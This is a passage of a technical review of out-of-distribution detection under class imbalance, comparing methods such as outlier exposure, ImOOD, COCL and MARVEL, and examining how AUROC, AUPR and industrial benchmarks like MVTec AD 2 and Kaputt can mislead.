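The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the logit fₖ(x) only has to represent the evidence. In the two-class example, ideal training followed by an ordinary softmax would correct both errors, giving the truck 99% and the house number 50%.

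In practice, none of the three remedies helped much. Wang and colleagues combined each with outlier exposure on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and got AUROCs between 0.893 and 0.896, slightly below the 0.899 without any correction. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, logit adjustment raised classification accuracy from 39.3% to 42.1% but left the AUROC at 0.726. Adjusting for the rarity of trucks presumably doesn't help if the network has learned too little about what they look like.

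### Pushing tail classes away from outliers

Wang and colleagues' own method therefore changes the features. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. For an image x with features z(x), the loss is

L(x) = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(z(x)·z(p)/τ) / Σ_{a∈A} exp(z(x)·z(a)/τ) ],

where P contains other images of the same class, and A contains all the images that x is compared with. The temperature τ, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

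Suppose a truck has a similarity of 0.8 to another truck and 0.6 to an outlier, and A contains only those two. The fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the similarity to the outlier to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002.

The method is "partial" because it applies this loss only to the half of the classes with the fewest images. Head classes are already fairly distinct from outliers and would dominate training if included. It is "asymmetric" because outliers appear only in A, so the loss pushes trucks away from outliers without pulling the outliers together. Outliers can be as unrelated as a lamp and a beach, so there is no reason to give them similar features.

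The gains in detection were modest. Averaged over six runs, the AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.910 on long-tailed CIFAR-10, from 0.729 to 0.733 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.663 to 0.680 on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed selection from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. NTOM scored higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.929, but Wang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

They tested the two design choices with house numbers as the OOD data, where their method's gain was relatively large. On CIFAR-10, neither choice helped on its own, but together they raised the AUROC from 0.953 with ordinary contrastive learning to 0.966. On CIFAR-100, either choice alone raised it from 0.781 to about 0.795, and both together raised it to 0.802. Results varied between runs by about as much as these differences.

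Classification improved more. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on tail classes rose from 20.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy on head classes stayed at about 54%. Much of the overall gain came from a separate step, in which Wang and colleagues gave the network a second set of normalisation and output layers and tuned them with logit adjustment on normal images alone. This raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 45.5%, so logit adjustment is useful when it isn't also used for detection.

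### What should the network say about an outlier?

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give auxiliary outliers the same probability for every class. If the classes are balanced, a classifier should also give this output for an image that contains no evidence for any class. But with long-tailed classes, such an image should get the class frequencies, here 99% aeroplane and 1% truck. To output 50% for each instead, the network has to treat the outlier as 100-to-1 evidence for a truck. The clear truck already gets 50% for each class, so training pushes outliers towards the same output as real trucks.

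One solution is to give outliers a long-tailed target. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that recent studies found such a target more effective than a uniform one. Those studies derived the target from the class sizes or from a trained classifier, but Miao and colleagues think an accurate target is hard to obtain. A detector also can't use the maximum softmax probability with such a target, since outliers would score 99%. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) uses the energy instead. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the aim of this loss as balancing the auxiliary outliers across classes.

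Another solution, used in NTOM, is to add an extra class for outliers. The network then no longer has to divide an outlier's probability among normal classes such as aeroplanes and trucks, and the probability of the extra class is the anomaly score. A later method, COCL, also uses an outlier class, but trains the network to separate outliers from head classes in one way and from tail classes in another.

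Liu and colleagues keep a separate output that estimates the probability that an image is normal, and correct it for class frequencies. Their method, ImOOD, multiplies this probability by

β(x) = Σₖ γₖ(x) · P(k | x) / πₖ,

where P(k | x) is the classifier's probability for class k. If γ is ½ for both classes in the example, β is about 25 for the truck and 1 for the house number, so the correction makes the truck look far more normal. Applied directly, it could produce probabilities above 1, so training includes a penalty for exceeding that limit.

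Using the class frequencies alone didn't improve detection. With a constant γ, the AUROC on long-tailed CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 0.901 to 0.898. It rose to 0.920 when the network learned a value of γ for each class, and to 0.922 when γ could also depend on the image. The formula correctly describes the direction of the bias, but most of the benefit came from learning γ, which the theory doesn't specify.

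### Different treatment for head and tail

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses an outlier class and two contrastive losses. One loss makes each tail class more compact and pushes it away from outliers. The other pulls outliers together and pushes them away from head classes, to stop the network from accepting outliers as members of a head class such as aeroplanes.

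Their first refinement gives each class its own temperature,

τₖ = τ · (1 − √(e/E) · √nₖ),

where e is the current pass through the data, E is the total number of passes, and nₖ is the class size divided by the length of the vector of all class sizes. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the temperature for aeroplanes falls by about 89% by the end of training, while the one for trucks falls by only 9%. A lower temperature strengthens the push or pull, so the change mostly affects head classes.

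The second refinement is to select which outliers to train on. Feng and colleagues sort them into three equal groups that resemble head classes, tail classes, or neither. They train on a mixture for the first three quarters of training and then only on the group that resembles neither.

On CIFAR-100, using an outlier class alone gave an AUROC of 0.739. Adding the two contrastive losses raised it only to 0.742, while the two refinements to how the method chose and weighted its examples together raised it to 0.761. The refinements therefore mattered more than the contrastive losses.

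*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) argues against balancing the data by weakening what the network learns about common (head) classes, because this can reduce accuracy. Its method, PATT, models each class's features as a distribution on a sphere. Training can then use an unlimited number of artificial comparisons, which partly makes up for the shortage of images from rare (tail) classes.

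### Learning from neighbouring images

Udayangani and colleagues start with a network pretrained on small ImageNet pictures, which has learned many features that it couldn't learn from 50 pictures of trucks. They readjust its normalisation layers to the new data and link each image to the seven others with the most similar features. A graph network repeatedly mixes each image's features with those of its neighbours. If most of an unusual truck's neighbours are trucks, the mixing makes its features more like those of a typical truck.

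This method's AUROC was 0.974 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 0.851 on long-tailed CIFAR-100. With balanced training data, it was 0.978 and 0.872, so imbalance lowered it only slightly. In the same comparison, outlier exposure's AUROC fell by 0.069 on CIFAR-10 and 0.110 on CIFAR-100.

Pretraining was essential. Adding the graph to features from a network trained from scratch lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.898 to 0.843. The graph contributed much less to detection than the paper's title suggests. When Udayangani and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network of the same size, which scored every image separately, the AUROC was still 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on CIFAR-100. The graph helped more with classifying tail classes. On CIFAR-10, it raised tail-class accuracy from 80.6% to 88.8% but lowered head-class accuracy from 94.6% to 90.7%.

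The graph also needs many test images at once. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.851 with the whole test set to 0.692 with batches of 512, which is lower than the AUROC of outlier exposure. The balanced test set also makes neighbours unusually easy to find, since a batch of 512 would contain only about two trucks if normal CIFAR-10 images arrived at their training frequencies.

### Experts for common and rare classes

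MARVEL, Anudeep and Sundaresan's method for medical images, trains three classifiers ("experts") on shared features. Each expert's logit adjustment adds t · log πₖ to the logit of each class k during training. The strength t is zero for one expert, the standard value for another and twice the standard value for the third.

In the two-class example, ideal experts would give the clear truck 50%, 99% and 99.99%. An equally clear aeroplane would get the same three values in reverse order, so the average is 83% for both. The standard expert alone would also give both the same value, so any benefit from averaging must come from differences in what real experts learn.

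Each expert also has an outlier class, and a fourth classifier learns only to separate normal images from auxiliary outliers. The anomaly score averages the fourth classifier's output with the mean outlier probability of the three experts.

Anudeep and Sundaresan tested MARVEL on photographs of retinas, skin lesions and bowel tissue, with an imbalance ratio of 50. Its average AUROCs were 0.911, 0.872 and 0.905, compared with 0.874, 0.823 and 0.831 for the best competing method on each. It also did better on rare classes. On the retinal images, MARVEL had the highest accuracy on these classes, while outlier exposure and Wang and colleagues' method had almost none.

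On images of the same kind as its training data but from classes that Anudeep and Sundaresan had left out, such as an unseen eye disease, MARVEL's AUROC was only 0.599 for retinas, 0.540 for skin and 0.692 for bowel tissue. Its averages were higher because they also included everyday photographs, which it detected almost perfectly. The weakness is serious because a clinic is much more likely to encounter an unseen disease than an everyday photograph.

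### Are the methods comparable?

The CIFAR and ImageNet methods share datasets, so their AUROCs can go side by side. All of these come from long-tailed training:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.723 | 0.610 | 0.538 | Liu and colleagues |
| Outlier exposure | 0.898 | 0.729 | 0.663 | Liu and colleagues |
| Partial contrastive loss | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.680 | Liu and colleagues |
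| COCL | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.739 | Liu and colleagues |
| COCL with ImOOD | 0.936 | 0.785 | 0.758 | Liu and colleagues |
| Pretrained network, softmax | 0.941 | 0.790 | 0.723 | Udayangani and colleagues |
| Pretrained network, graph | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.748 | Udayangani and colleagues |
| Outlier exposure | 0.886 | 0.729 | 0.684 | Feng and colleagues |
| COCL | 0.917 | 0.747 | 0.721 | Feng and colleagues |
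| Refined separate class learning | 0.935 | 0.761 | 0.789 | Feng and colleagues |

Small differences between AUROCs reported in different papers mean little, because the same method's score varies from paper to paper. COCL's AUROC on ImageNet is 0.739 in one paper, 0.721 in another and 0.699 in Udayangani and colleagues' results. The energy version of outlier exposure varies even more on ImageNet, from 0.648 in Wang and colleagues' results to 0.756 in Feng and colleagues'. In Feng and colleagues' table, it scores higher than four methods designed for long-tailed data, including COCL, although its classification accuracy is only 35.7%.

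FPR95 would be a worse basis for comparison because some published tables may mix two versions of it. Wang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. Liu and colleagues and Udayangani and colleagues describe treating in-distribution images as positive, but they list the same figures for Wang and colleagues' method.

The main tables in these papers don't give false positive rates for head and tail classes separately. They do separate classification accuracy, shown here in percent:

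| Method | CIFAR-10, head | CIFAR-10, tail | CIFAR-100, head | CIFAR-100, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 84.9 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 18.0 |
| Partial contrastive loss | 86.1 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 26.7 |
| COCL | 85.2 | 77.9 | 63.4 | 29.4 |
| Refined separate class learning | 87.5 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 22.9 |
| Pretrained network, softmax | 93.2 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 38.2 |
| Pretrained network, graph | 90.7 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 51.2 |

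The figures for refined separate class learning come from Feng and colleagues, and the rest come from Udayangani and colleagues. Better classification of tail classes doesn't guarantee better detection. On CIFAR-100, the partial contrastive loss raised tail accuracy by almost nine percentage points but AUROC by only 0.004.

### Do the gains depend on auxiliary outliers?

Almost all these methods train on auxiliary outliers, which account for much of their advantage over softmax. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the AUROC by 0.175, and the partial contrastive loss added only another 0.012. The outliers for ImageNet were also unusually suitable because they came from the same collection as the OOD test images. Wang and colleagues took 517,711 outlier images from 500 classes of the larger ImageNet-22k and the test images from 1,000 of its other classes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution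 Detection* notes that some researchers question whether detectors should train on OOD data at all.

Some gains remain without real outliers. Liu and colleagues trained ImOOD with artificial outliers on another long-tailed version of ImageNet and compared it with an earlier method that corrects a trained network for class frequencies. ImOOD's AUROC was higher on all four OOD datasets, by 0.012 to 0.036.

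Pretraining can replace much of what outliers contribute. When Udayangani and colleagues removed the outlier term from their loss, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.974 to 0.970, although the outliers were still in the training graph and had helped to readjust the normalisation layers. Removing 153 pretraining classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered the AUROC only to 0.966, which suggests that the result did not depend much on the pretraining images including the rare classes.

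MARVEL shows the limits of training on unsuitable outliers. Removing its outlier classifier lowered the average AUROC by about 0.1 on each medical dataset. But that classifier was trained on everyday ImageNet photographs, which prepare it well for detecting other everyday photographs but poorly for detecting an unfamiliar eye disease.

Miao and colleagues try to correct this mismatch while the detector is in use. Their score starts with the sum of the exponentials of the logits, where a higher value means more normal. Images that score more than three standard deviations below the training average count as probable OOD inputs. The detector keeps a running average, Pₖ, of what outliers and these images produce for each class, and changes the score to

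Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / (1 + Pₖ).

Suppose the averages are 99 for "aeroplane" and 1 for "truck". An image of a house number with exponentials of 198 and 2 originally scores 200. An image of a truck with exponentials of 10 and 50 scores 60, so the truck looks more anomalous. The new scores are about 3 for the house number and 25 for the truck, so the house number now looks more anomalous.

The correction relies on the detector's own predictions about which images are OOD. If the detector mistakes trucks for OOD inputs, those trucks raise the average for "truck" and make later trucks look more anomalous. Miao and colleagues therefore add a training loss that evens out the energies of head and tail classes before the detector starts making those predictions.

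## What do benchmark scores show when anomalies are rare?

Many of the scores in the earlier sections come from test sets with a far higher proportion of anomalies than a detector would encounter in use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. If it screens 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies, it catches 95 anomalies and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, so its precision is 1.9%.

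On a test set with equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. If π is the anomaly rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If 0.1% of inputs are anomalies, a detector that catches 95% of them needs a false positive rate of about 0.095%, or one false alarm per 1,050 normal inputs, for half its alarms to be real.

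### AUROC stays the same while precision falls

AUROC measures how often a detector scores an anomaly above a normal input, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The toy detector in the first section ordered nine of 12 pairs correctly. Replacing each normal input with ten copies makes this 90 of 120, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But at a threshold of 0.6, the detector now flags ten normal inputs instead of one, along with the same two anomalies, so precision drops from 2/3 to 1/6. AUPR also drops, from 0.76 to 0.43.

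Two other common metrics also depend on the anomaly rate. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's decisions and the true labels:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of inputs that the detector correctly and wrongly accepts. The MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with 95% recall at a 5% false positive rate has these values:

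| Anomaly rate | AUROC | AUPR | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

AUPR falls more slowly than precision because it also averages over stricter thresholds. A user who can accept missing half the anomalies could raise the threshold until about half the alarms are real, even when only 0.1% of inputs are anomalies.

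### Scores that guessing can reach

Hermary and colleagues generated random predictions at anomaly rates from 1% to 99%. The average AUROC and MCC stayed at chance level throughout, while AUPR rose almost in step with the anomaly rate. Here are the rates they list for some common test sets, with the F1 score of a detector that simply flags everything, which follows from the rate:

| Test set | Anomaly rate | AUPR of random scores | F1 from flagging everything |
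|---|---|---|---|
| UCR time series | 0.19% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| MVTec, pixels | 3.33% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| SWaT water-treatment sensors | 12.14% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| VisA industrial photographs, images | 55.50% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| MVTec, images | 72.93% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, one class normal | 90.00% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An AUPR of 0.85 would be outstanding on the UCR archive but worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. High values are also hard to interpret when most samples are anomalies. When Hermary and colleagues computed AUPR for every combination of recall and false positive rate at CIFAR-10's anomaly rate, more than 40% of the combinations scored about 0.95.

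A single AUROC can be unreliable even when the average is stable. In the most imbalanced simulations, runs that scored above chance did so by about 0.25 on average, so a random detector could easily reach 0.75 by luck. A test set with a single anomaly should produce deviations of about that size, because the anomaly's random rank makes every AUROC from 0 to 1 equally likely. The cause is probably the small number of anomalies. The UCR archive has an anomaly rate of only 0.19%, but its 14 million time points include about 27,000 anomalous ones. These come from just 250 anomalous segments, so they are far from independent.

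### Which numbers belong together?

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against the common recommendation to replace AUROC with AUPR whenever anomalies are rare. Correcting a pair in which a normal example outranks an anomaly raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR much more near the top. AUPR therefore suits a fraud team that can investigate only the 50 most suspicious payments better than it suits a cancer screening programme, which also needs to find patients with middling scores. McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPR can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common, at the expense of other groups.

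Reporting several metrics is most useful when anomalies are rare. Hermary and colleagues found that the four metrics they compared largely agreed at anomaly rates between 10% and 28%. The metrics agreed less at rates below 6%, where F1 and AUROC agreed least.

A useful report would give the number of anomalies and their rate, the AUROC, and the AUPR next to its chance level. It would also give recall and the false positive rate at a threshold chosen in advance, so that readers can calculate precision for the anomaly rate they expect in their own work.

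Precision measured on a test set can be badly misleading if anomalies are much rarer in practice. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of photographs of retail items from Amazon's logistics operations. The best classifier in the paper had a recall of 97.7% at a precision of 50%. But 31.8% of the test images showed a defect, so the classifier had to flag about 46% of the undamaged items to reach that recall. If only 1% of items had defects, precision at the same threshold would be about 2%. At a much more practical threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 59.4%. Precision there would be about 37% if 1% of items had defects.

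### A crude detector that does well

The right metric doesn't help if the datasets test the wrong ability. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) tests a deliberately simple detector called Quantiles. It checks whether each feature's value is below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of that feature in the training data. The anomaly score is the share of features outside this range, so a payment with three extreme features out of ten scores 0.3.

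On ADBench, a collection of mostly tabular datasets, Quantiles had the second-best average rank by AUROC among five detectors trained only on normal data. It ranked behind DTE, which is based on diffusion models, and slightly ahead of the neural methods Deep SVDD and GOAD and a one-class support vector machine. None of the differences between Quantiles and the other detectors was statistically significant.

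Yet Quantiles can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. Suppose the normal points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on (0, 0). An anomaly at the centre has an ordinary value for each coordinate, so it scores 0. The points at the far left, right, top and bottom of the circle, about 20% of the normal data, each have one extreme coordinate and score 0.5. The detector therefore gives the only anomaly the same score as the points it ranks as most normal.

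The result suggests that many of the anomalies in ADBench have extreme values in single features. Deep methods may still help, because a non-significant difference can still be real and Röchner and colleagues used only standard settings. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, for example, a normalising flow had the best average AUROC across 47 of these datasets. A user also can't tell from an average rank whether a detector suits anomalies like the one inside the ring.

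### Benchmarks for similar applications

Röchner and colleagues propose dividing benchmarks into "scenarios", each covering applications with the same technical requirements, including the type of data, the kind of anomaly, the anomaly rate, the available labels and the required speed. Two hospital systems could belong to different scenarios if one monitors patients in real time and the other checks old records once a month. Checking medical records might share a scenario with searching astronomical data for new phenomena if their requirements match.

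The metric would also depend on the scenario. For detecting and locating defects in photographs, they recommend AUPR for pixels and AUROC for whole images. For database errors, they suggest giving a detector a higher score for finding more kinds of error, since repeated copies of the same error have one cause. They also want researchers to test parts of a detector separately, such as the step that rescales the data, because rescaling can hide the extreme values that reveal an anomaly.

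Röchner and colleagues discuss the objection that the field could split into many small benchmarks with no common reference point, and that researchers could choose whichever scenario or metric favours their method. They reply that a broad average allows only shallow comparisons, and that the community should fix the metrics for each scenario in advance. They would create a scenario only if it covered enough applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike.

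The number of possible scenarios is still a problem. Röchner and colleagues list example properties that allow 9,720 combinations if each property takes a single value, while ADBench has 57 datasets. They don't propose testing every combination, but testing even a small fraction would leave few datasets for each. Users may also not know which scenario applies to them, because they often can't predict the kind of anomaly. Röchner and colleagues haven't yet tested whether results transfer better within a scenario than across a mixed collection. Publishing results for each dataset and each kind of anomaly would be a smaller step that keeps the common reference point.

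### When a truck counts as an anomaly

Many results in earlier sections come from relabelling an ordinary image dataset, for example by treating cats in CIFAR-10 as normal and the other nine classes as anomalies. Hermary and colleagues attribute this practice to a shortage of datasets made for anomaly detection. Its advantages are that the labels are reliable and that the test set has enough anomalies, 9,000 in the CIFAR-10 example, to measure recall precisely.

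In some benchmarks, most of the test examples are anomalies, which can make a poor detector look precise. If about 90% of the test set were anomalies, a detector with 50% recall and a 20% false positive rate would have a precision of 96%. At an anomaly rate of 1%, the same detector's precision would be 2.5%.

Relabelling also changes what the detector has to find. A truck differs from a cat in almost every part of the image, while a scratched metal nut differs from a good one in a few pixels. The truck is an anomaly only because someone chose cats as the normal class, so a badly underexposed photograph of a cat still counts as normal, although a camera operator might want an alarm.

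When a benchmark treats some classes as normal and others as anomalies, the average score depends heavily on which classes are in the test. With the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal, Yamaç and colleagues' detector caught nearly all the 2s but few of the 9s. Neither result predicts how well it would detect a smudge or a torn page. Using nine normal classes and one anomalous class instead lowers the anomaly rate to about 10%, but still tests only whether the detector can recognize a new class.

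Dedicated datasets can have a milder version of this problem. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent industrial datasets contain only four or five types of defect, often made by damaging objects in a laboratory, while a real production line might have more than 20. Some of these are "logical" defects, such as a missing component. Detecting a missing screw requires knowing that a screw should be there, because nothing in the image looks damaged.

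### Tuning on the test anomalies

Choosing a version of a model by its test score inflates results on industrial photographs, as it did on Hossain and colleagues' graphs. Baitieva and colleagues found that papers often use the test set to decide when to stop training, or report only the best result from any point in training. Some papers also crop the edges off every image, which removes false alarms there but would also hide any defects.

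To see how much the stopping point matters, Baitieva and colleagues held back 10% of the training data from VAD, a set of industrial photographs that includes defects in its training data. They stopped training according to performance on these images and compared the result with training for a fixed number of passes:

| Detector | AUROC, fixed length | AUROC, early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 0.684 | 0.825 |
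| CSFlow | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.844 | 0.866 |

These gains are legitimate because the test images weren't used to choose the stopping point. But they show how much choosing it on the test set could inflate a score. SimpleNet gained 0.141, far more than the gap between the other two detectors. A developer with only normal images couldn't have made the same choice.

F1-max, a popular metric, also uses the test labels. It tries every threshold on the test set and reports the highest F1 score. On the MVTec images taken together, every detector has an F1-max of at least 0.84, because one possible threshold flags every image. A detector in a factory must use a threshold chosen beforehand, so its F1 score will usually be lower.

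*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage from an earlier detector, SuperAD, which used labelled test images to choose the threshold with the best F1 score for each type of product. SuperADD instead reserves an eighth of its normal training images, takes the 95th percentile of their pixel scores, and multiplies it by a constant to set the threshold. Roming and colleagues found that constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well in their experiments, so some knowledge of defects may have entered through the choice of constant.

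Anomaly detectors' thresholds aren't always good. In one photograph of sheet metal, the detector gave a scratch high anomaly scores, but the threshold kept only part of it. Such errors are normal when using a detector, and a benchmark score that doesn't reflect them is of little use to a factory.

### Harder industrial photographs

The original MVTec AD dataset no longer separates good detectors from better ones, as some papers report image AUROCs above 0.999. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement with eight types of product and more than 8,000 high-resolution images. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects, and normal products that vary a lot. MVTec, the company behind both datasets, provides only defect-free images for training and keeps the labels for part of the test set private. Researchers must submit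 their predictions for that part to a server, which makes it much harder to tune a detector to those labels.

Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, compared the old and new datasets with the same method. INP-Former uses features from a pretrained DINOv2 network. It extracts a few typical patterns, or prototypes, from each test image and tries to reconstruct the features from them. Normal areas should be easy to reconstruct, since they make up most of the image, and defects should be hard. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained it for each dataset and got these results, using the public test images for MVTec AD 2:

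| Metric | MVTec AD | VisA | MVTec AD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, images | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.634 |
| AUROC, pixels | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.880 |
| AU-PRO, limit 0.30 | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.549 |
| AU-PRO, limit 0.05 | not given | not given | 0.267 |

AU-PRO measures how well a detector locates defects. At each threshold, it averages the share of each defective region that the detector covers, so a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. It then averages the result over false positive rates up to a limit. In MVTec AD, where 3.3% of pixels are defective, a false positive rate of 0.30 means flagging almost nine normal pixels for every defective pixel in the dataset. At a rate of 0.05, the ratio is about 1.5. On MVTec AD 2, the pixel AUROC is 0.880, but the AU-PRO with a limit of 0.05 is only 0.267.

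Changes in lighting explain little of the drop from 0.997 to 0.634. Even under regular lighting, the average image AUROC on MVTec AD 2 was only 0.682. The products seem to be the main difficulty. The AUROC was 0.775 for walnuts, but 0.525 for cans and 0.461 for wall plugs, which is no better than guessing. These figures come from one training run and few normal test images, so the results for individual products are uncertain.

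INP-Former had a nearly perfect AUROC on the older dataset, MVTec AD, but it missed 36% of the 250 images with the smallest defects when Liang and Osorio Rivera used one threshold for all 15 product types. They set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of normal test images. AUROC is usually calculated separately for each product and then averaged, so differences in score scale between products don't lower it.

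Settings that worked on the older datasets also failed to carry over to MVTec AD 2. INP-Former normally uses six prototypes per image, which is clearly better than one on MVTec AD and VisA. On MVTec AD 2, one prototype gave a higher AU-PRO than six on the public images and both private test sets.

### Which detector is best on MVTec AD 2?

Which detector scores higher can depend on the metric. On a private test set that mixes familiar and new lighting, PatchCore, which compares small image patches with stored normal ones, had a higher AU-PRO than EfficientAD, another detector, at both image sizes tested. With the larger images, the scores were 0.358 and 0.253. But PatchCore's F1 score for pixels was only 0.034, compared with 0.080 for EfficientAD. The most likely explanation is a poor threshold, because F1, unlike AU-PRO, depends on a single threshold.

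Newer methods have raised the F1 scores considerably. These are averages over the eight products:

| Detector | Same lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| EfficientAD | 0.154 | 0.080 |
| SuperAD | 0.478 | 0.432 |
| ISVL | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| SuperADD | 0.574 | 0.544 |

Like PatchCore, SuperADD stores features of normal image patches and measures how far a new patch is from the nearest one, but it takes the features from DINOv3, a much larger network. It changes the brightness of the training images to prepare for new lighting, and fills gaps in the areas it flags. It uses the same settings for all products, whereas successful entries in the previous year's competition often adjusted theirs for each product. SuperADD still scored only 0.116 on cans under the usual lighting and 0.004 under mixed lighting. It often failed to detect thin scratches and missing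 parts.

### Real production lines and warehouses

Baitieva and colleagues trained eight detectors on eight other industrial datasets, with the same image size and no tuning on test images. Their results for VAD include a measure that factories use. It sets the threshold so that the detector misses 2% of defective parts, then counts how many good parts pass without an alarm:

| Detector | AUROC on VisA | AUROC on VAD | Good parts passed on VAD |
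|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.903 | 0.880 | 16.5% |
| Reverse distillation | 0.950 | 0.847 | 20.1% |
| GLASS | 0.942 | 0.792 | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 0.908 | 0.697 | 5.3% |

GLASS is one of the methods with an AUROC above 0.999 on MVTec AD, but the older PatchCore did much better than GLASS on VAD. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that methods like GLASS and SimpleNet perform poorly on complex datasets because they are trained on artificial defects. Even PatchCore, with an AUROC of 0.880 on VAD, would send 83.5% of the good parts to a human inspector if the factory could miss at most 2% of defects.

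The Kaputt photographs are harder still for detectors that haven't trained on defects. They show more than 48,000 different items in random positions, with at most three reference images per item. No detector without that training had an AUROC above 0.570. The best score came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do. PatchCore scored 0.547, partly because it flagged harmless differences in position and packaging.

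A classifier trained on all the labelled images, including roughly 25,000 defects, scored 0.943. When Höfer and colleagues reduced the share of defects in the training data to 1%, a classifier of the same general type scored 0.744.
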